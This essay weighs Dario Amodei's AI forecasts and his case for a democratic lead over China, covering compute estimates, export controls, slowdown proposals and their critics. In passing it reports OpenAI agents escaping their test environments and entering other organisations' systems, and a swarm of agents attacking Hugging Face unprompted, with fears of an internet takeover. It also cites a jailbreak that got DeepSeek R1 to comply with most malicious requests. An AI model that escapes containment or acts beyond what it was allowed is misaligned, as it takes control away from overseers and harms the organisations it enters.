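Several US companies have millions of chips, as Amodei said they would. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents and that five US companies own a combined total of around 14 million H100-equivalents, over 70% of the world's AI compute. The AI labs rent much of this. An Epoch AI newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million and says Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025.

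*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about 9 to 1. Other estimates are higher or lower, depending on what they count. Epoch's ownership figures give about 14 to 1 but leave out smuggled and rented chips. Its customs data give about 7 to 1, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the US and 10% in China. ChinaTalk counts rented chips as Chinese, which gives China about a seventh of the world's total.

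China as a whole has "millions of chips" by ChinaTalk's count, but many companies share them. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gap was two- or threefold, and he expected it to grow greatly. It seems to have grown only modestly, though his comparison and Parrack's involve different companies.

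### Why is the lag in models so small?

A large gap in compute can produce a small capability lag, partly because training a given model gets cheaper each year. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a lab with 1/r of the leader's compute can train the same model ln r / ln g years later. With Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly fall and Parrack's figure of a 3.5-fold compute gap between labs, the delay is about 11 months. If costs fell tenfold a year, it would be six and a half months. Distillation and published research shorten the delay further, so a lag of three to eight months is not surprising.

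The faster costs fall, the shorter the lead that a given advantage in chips provides, which is a problem for Amodei's argument that falling costs make the controls more important. If costs fall fourfold each year, the 12-24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would require each leading US lab to have 4 to 16 times the compute of its Chinese rival, unless the US also stopped distillation.

A country with nine times the chips can also run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model, which Parrack compares to having nine times as many AI workers. It can run more experiments, too. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, and expects the benefit to increase as AI does more of the research. If so, the lag could widen even though it has been stable so far.

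China's lag stayed at around three or four months on the general indexes while the US banned the H20, lifted the ban and licensed the H200. But few chips moved as a result of those decisions, so the steady lag is little evidence for or against the controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips should be a better test, because ChinaTalk estimates that such chips make up over a third of China's compute. If the US enforces the rule and Amodei is right, the lag should grow in 2027.

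### Has powerful AI arrived?

Which of Amodei's two worlds comes about depends on who has powerful AI, and in December 2026 nobody had it by his definition. The best models were much closer to it than they had been in January 2025. They could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

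But models that excel at mathematics and code don't yet meet the standard in his op-ed, which is Nobel-level ability across most of science and engineering. They are also hard to leave unsupervised. Parrack describes OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months.

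The forecast period has another year left. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028, which is compatible with 2027 but less definite. Amodei has since joined other technology leaders in calling for slower development, so developers could deliberately delay its arrival.

So far, the evidence suggests an unequal bipolar world more than a unipolar one. Both countries have models near the frontier, but the US can run far more copies of them. Amodei has no name for this outcome in his essay, because he assumed that a country without enough chips would also lack such models.

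### Objections to the controls

DeepSeek's workarounds for slower chips support Brookings' objection that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Anthropic replies that efficient methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them requires compute for many experiments. The behaviour of Chinese companies supports Anthropic's view. Epoch estimates that buyers of smuggled chips may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would make little sense if scarcity helped them on balance. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also concludes, from visits to Chinese labs, that compute shortages are holding them back.

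Jensen Huang objected that the controls give Huawei a protected market. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit. During 2025, after official H20 sales stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. However, Beijing's own import limits also protected Huawei, and Huawei's main difficulty is production. It lacks the advanced memory and chipmaking equipment that the controls also restrict, so it can't quickly make more chips to meet extra demand. The objection is stronger over the 10 to 15 years in which Amodei expected China to catch up, and weaker if, as he believes, the next few years are decisive.

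Theft is the most serious problem for his claim that chips matter most, because export controls can limit how widely China uses a stolen model but can't stop China from having it. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one participant objected that China and several other countries could steal the first powerful models almost immediately. The reply was that they probably wouldn't have enough compute to run them at a competitive scale. With a nine-to-one disadvantage, that would be true of work that needs millions of copies, such as automating a large part of the economy, but a few thousand copies might be enough for hacking or weapons design. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" while other states can steal or distil its models, and says that the leading labs are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

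## Should democracies try to keep a lead in AI?

By September 2026, Amodei was asking for time to make powerful AI safe. A lead of a year or two would give democracies that time, but the actual lead was only months. His original plan was to turn a lead into lasting military superiority. That plan also depends on developers controlling the AI they build and on democratic governments using it with restraint, and the events of 2026 gave reasons to doubt both.

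### The entente strategy

Amodei proposed the strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that powerful AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw "no strong reason" to think it would favour democracy or peace, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore thought democracies would have to work to make AI favour them.

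Amodei's "current guess" was that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

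China's rulers would find this bargain harder to accept than most. Amodei also hoped that the coalition would win the "information war" by giving people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments couldn't block. A ruling party that accepted the bargain would therefore be giving up its rivalry with the democracies and, if the plan worked, eventually its hold on power. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, identified the combination of the bargain and the information campaign as the new part of the plan.

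The strategy works only if the coalition can win a lead, the lead lasts long enough to matter, it gives the coalition power over rivals, and democracies use that power well. Amodei's plan for winning the lead relied on chip controls. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argued that the lead might last because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may keep pulling ahead. To illustrate the power a lead could bring, he imagined 50 million AI "geniuses" working for one country's armed forces, and thought other countries would have as much chance against them as mice against humans.

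### How Amodei's position moved

Amodei wrote little in 2024 about how democracies might misuse AI, but he addressed the subject in his January 2026 essay. Among those he feared might use AI to seize power, he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. A government normally needs many people to cooperate if it wants to repress its population, but AI tools need few operators. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons, with safeguards, because democracies may need them to defend themselves, but he worried that a handful of people could then command a drone army without anyone else's consent.

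In May, Anthropic's *2028* paper described two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens the chip controls and curbs distillation, and US models are 12-24 months ahead by 2028. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that US labs release in 2028. In the second, which Anthropic warned against, Washington does neither and Chinese models are only a few months behind, about the same gap as in December 2026.

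In a June essay, Amodei again proposed a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But he also worried that governments' first steps on AI risk were at least a year behind the technology.

By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6-12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could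 greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

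Amodei's views on chips stayed the same. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He expected the US lead to widen over the next three to five years. On 30 November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the proposals include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

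Amodei's forecast dates have changed less than his advice. In January 2025 he thought powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026-2027. A year later he saw a decent chance of it within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, and Anthropic expects it by 2028 in its paper. He no longer tells democracies to scale quickly, and he now sets limits on what they may do with AI. He still wants them to stay ahead of China by denying it chips.

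Keeping rivals back can be consistent with slowing down. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he was most worried about a race between equals. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies are more likely to skip safety tests and governments are more reluctant to regulate them. It also says Chinese labs take fewer precautions, and that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models.

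### Can the US afford to slow down?

Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is almost exactly the lead that Anthropic hopes for, but on most measures the US lead in 2026 was about three to eight months. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, US labs could delay by a total of three to eight months before losing that lead. Going at half speed instead of stopping would make the lead last twice as long, but the total delay would be the same. This limit supports the complaint in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The estimate is too pessimistic to the extent that Chinese labs learn from US models, because slower US progress would then give them less to copy.

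Parrack thinks the US can accept pacing its AI development because doing so may slow it little or not at all overall. Accidents with misaligned agents have already delayed companies. He also thinks the US advantage in compute matters more than a few months of research, because compute speeds up later research too. The US could therefore let its lead in models shrink for a while and still recover it.

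Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while US companies keep theirs separate. By the estimates in the previous section, all of China's compute together would exceed OpenAI's. But over a third of China's compute is rented abroad, where the US can try to cut it off. His argument also makes a slowdown depend on the chip controls. If they failed, the US would give up time without the advantage that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

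Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any realistic lead would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as possible without losing.

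He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to control very capable AI. If it takes one or two years, a lead of that length could be long enough. If it takes ten years, the 12-24 month lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be far too short unless it kept growing.

### Would the winner control what it had built?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, criticized the strategy soon after Amodei proposed it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to US security interests. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else.

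Amodei replied to arguments like this in January 2026. He thinks it is a mistake to deduce from first principles that AI will seek power, because models pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training data and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. But he accepted that loss of control was a real risk, and by September he thought it serious enough to justify slowing the whole industry. The incidents of 2026 support Tegmark's claim that companies control their agents poorly today, but they don't show whether the problem can be solved in time. Amodei still believes it can, and he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

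Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks what it means to lead, in which abilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would bring military dominance when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. If AI grows powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the US will still control it.

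Anthropic's paper answers part of this. It gives the length of the lead Anthropic wants and names other fronts besides model intelligence, including how widely each country uses AI and whose systems other countries buy. Anthropic acknowledges that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. The paper's best example of a short lead that matters is hacking. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, China could have used the flaws it found before anyone fixed them. Anthropic also says that armies can field new AI abilities in weeks. That is plausible for software, but better drones still have to be manufactured, and the paper doesn't explain how a 12-month lead would produce lasting superiority in that kind of hardware.

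### Would a lead make China more dangerous?

When one country arms to protect itself, a rival may see a threat and arm in turn, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The entente risks provoking this response because it aims at superiority. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that powerful AI might be able to find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He was explaining why nuclear weapons might not protect democracies, but a Chinese general could see the same passage as a reason to fear a US lead. China might then race harder, or sabotage the leader before the gap became permanent.

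Amodei answers that a balance of power wouldn't be safe either, because a small lead may grow by itself, and autocracies could still use AI to repress their own people indefinitely even if neither side pulled ahead. Anthropic adds that an overwhelming US advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage to obtain cooperation. But if a lead is valuable because it can grow by itself, the other side has a reason to act early. The offer to share benefits is supposed to ease the fear of being left behind, but it would work only if Beijing believed it.

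*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, rejects the division into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic, and that the question should be whether a state is aggressive. By that test, it says, the US is a poor choice to control powerful AI. Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of internal repression, but also of hacking companies and governments around the world and exporting surveillance technology. Those are reasons to keep powerful AI from China, but they don't show that the US can be trusted with a monopoly on it.

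Beijing called the September essay a Cold War script. Some Americans agreed, including Shultz (2026), whose *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* notes that Amodei had just described his position on China to CBS News as "hawkish". Amodei says he bears China no animus and singles it out because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. The Cold War comparison is fair, given that he wrote in 2024 that the world seemed "headed for a second cold war". But it doesn't settle whether the policy is wise, and the US and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties during the first Cold War.

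### Anthropic's commercial interest

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but doesn't trust him to act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve their current ranking. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which went ahead in November.

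Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said it was the only leading AI company to refuse customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions. Anthropic loses sales under this policy but also keeps its models away from competitors, so the policy is mixed evidence of its motives. Its support for chip controls is also mixed evidence, because the controls hold back its Chinese rivals whether or not they make the world safer.

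Karpf's more practical objection concerns the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he made them one of his principles for legislation. A requirement that Congress backed with penalties would meet most of Karpf's objection.

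### How one democracy used its power in 2026

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Jacob Helberg, the architect of the US-led AI supply-chain partnership Pax Silica, defended the action in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). He called it a brief curb on foreign access to the Fable and Mythos models, meant to keep infrastructure safe.

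Amodei had written in January that AI companies need close watching, and in this case a government restrained one within days. But he also wanted limits on governments, which were hard to find here. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, yet Lawfare concludes that the US now has a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the arrangement worked. None of this involved the mass surveillance or propaganda that Amodei treats as red lines, so it is only a partial test of his assumption that democracies will use AI well.

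The episode does more damage to the carrot, the entente's offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. In June those countries learned that Washington could cut off foreign users of the best US models without warning, which gives even close allies a reason to want their own models or to keep using open-weight Chinese ones.

### Can rivals still reach agreements?

The US and China opened talks on AI while competing hard. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China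 said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Anthropic had argued in May that engagement with China is most likely to be productive when the US has a large lead. These talks began when the US led by only a few months and chip controls were in force, so neither the rivalry nor the narrow gap prevented them. They haven't yet produced a published commitment that either side could verify, and Amodei's plan for global coordination depends on verification.
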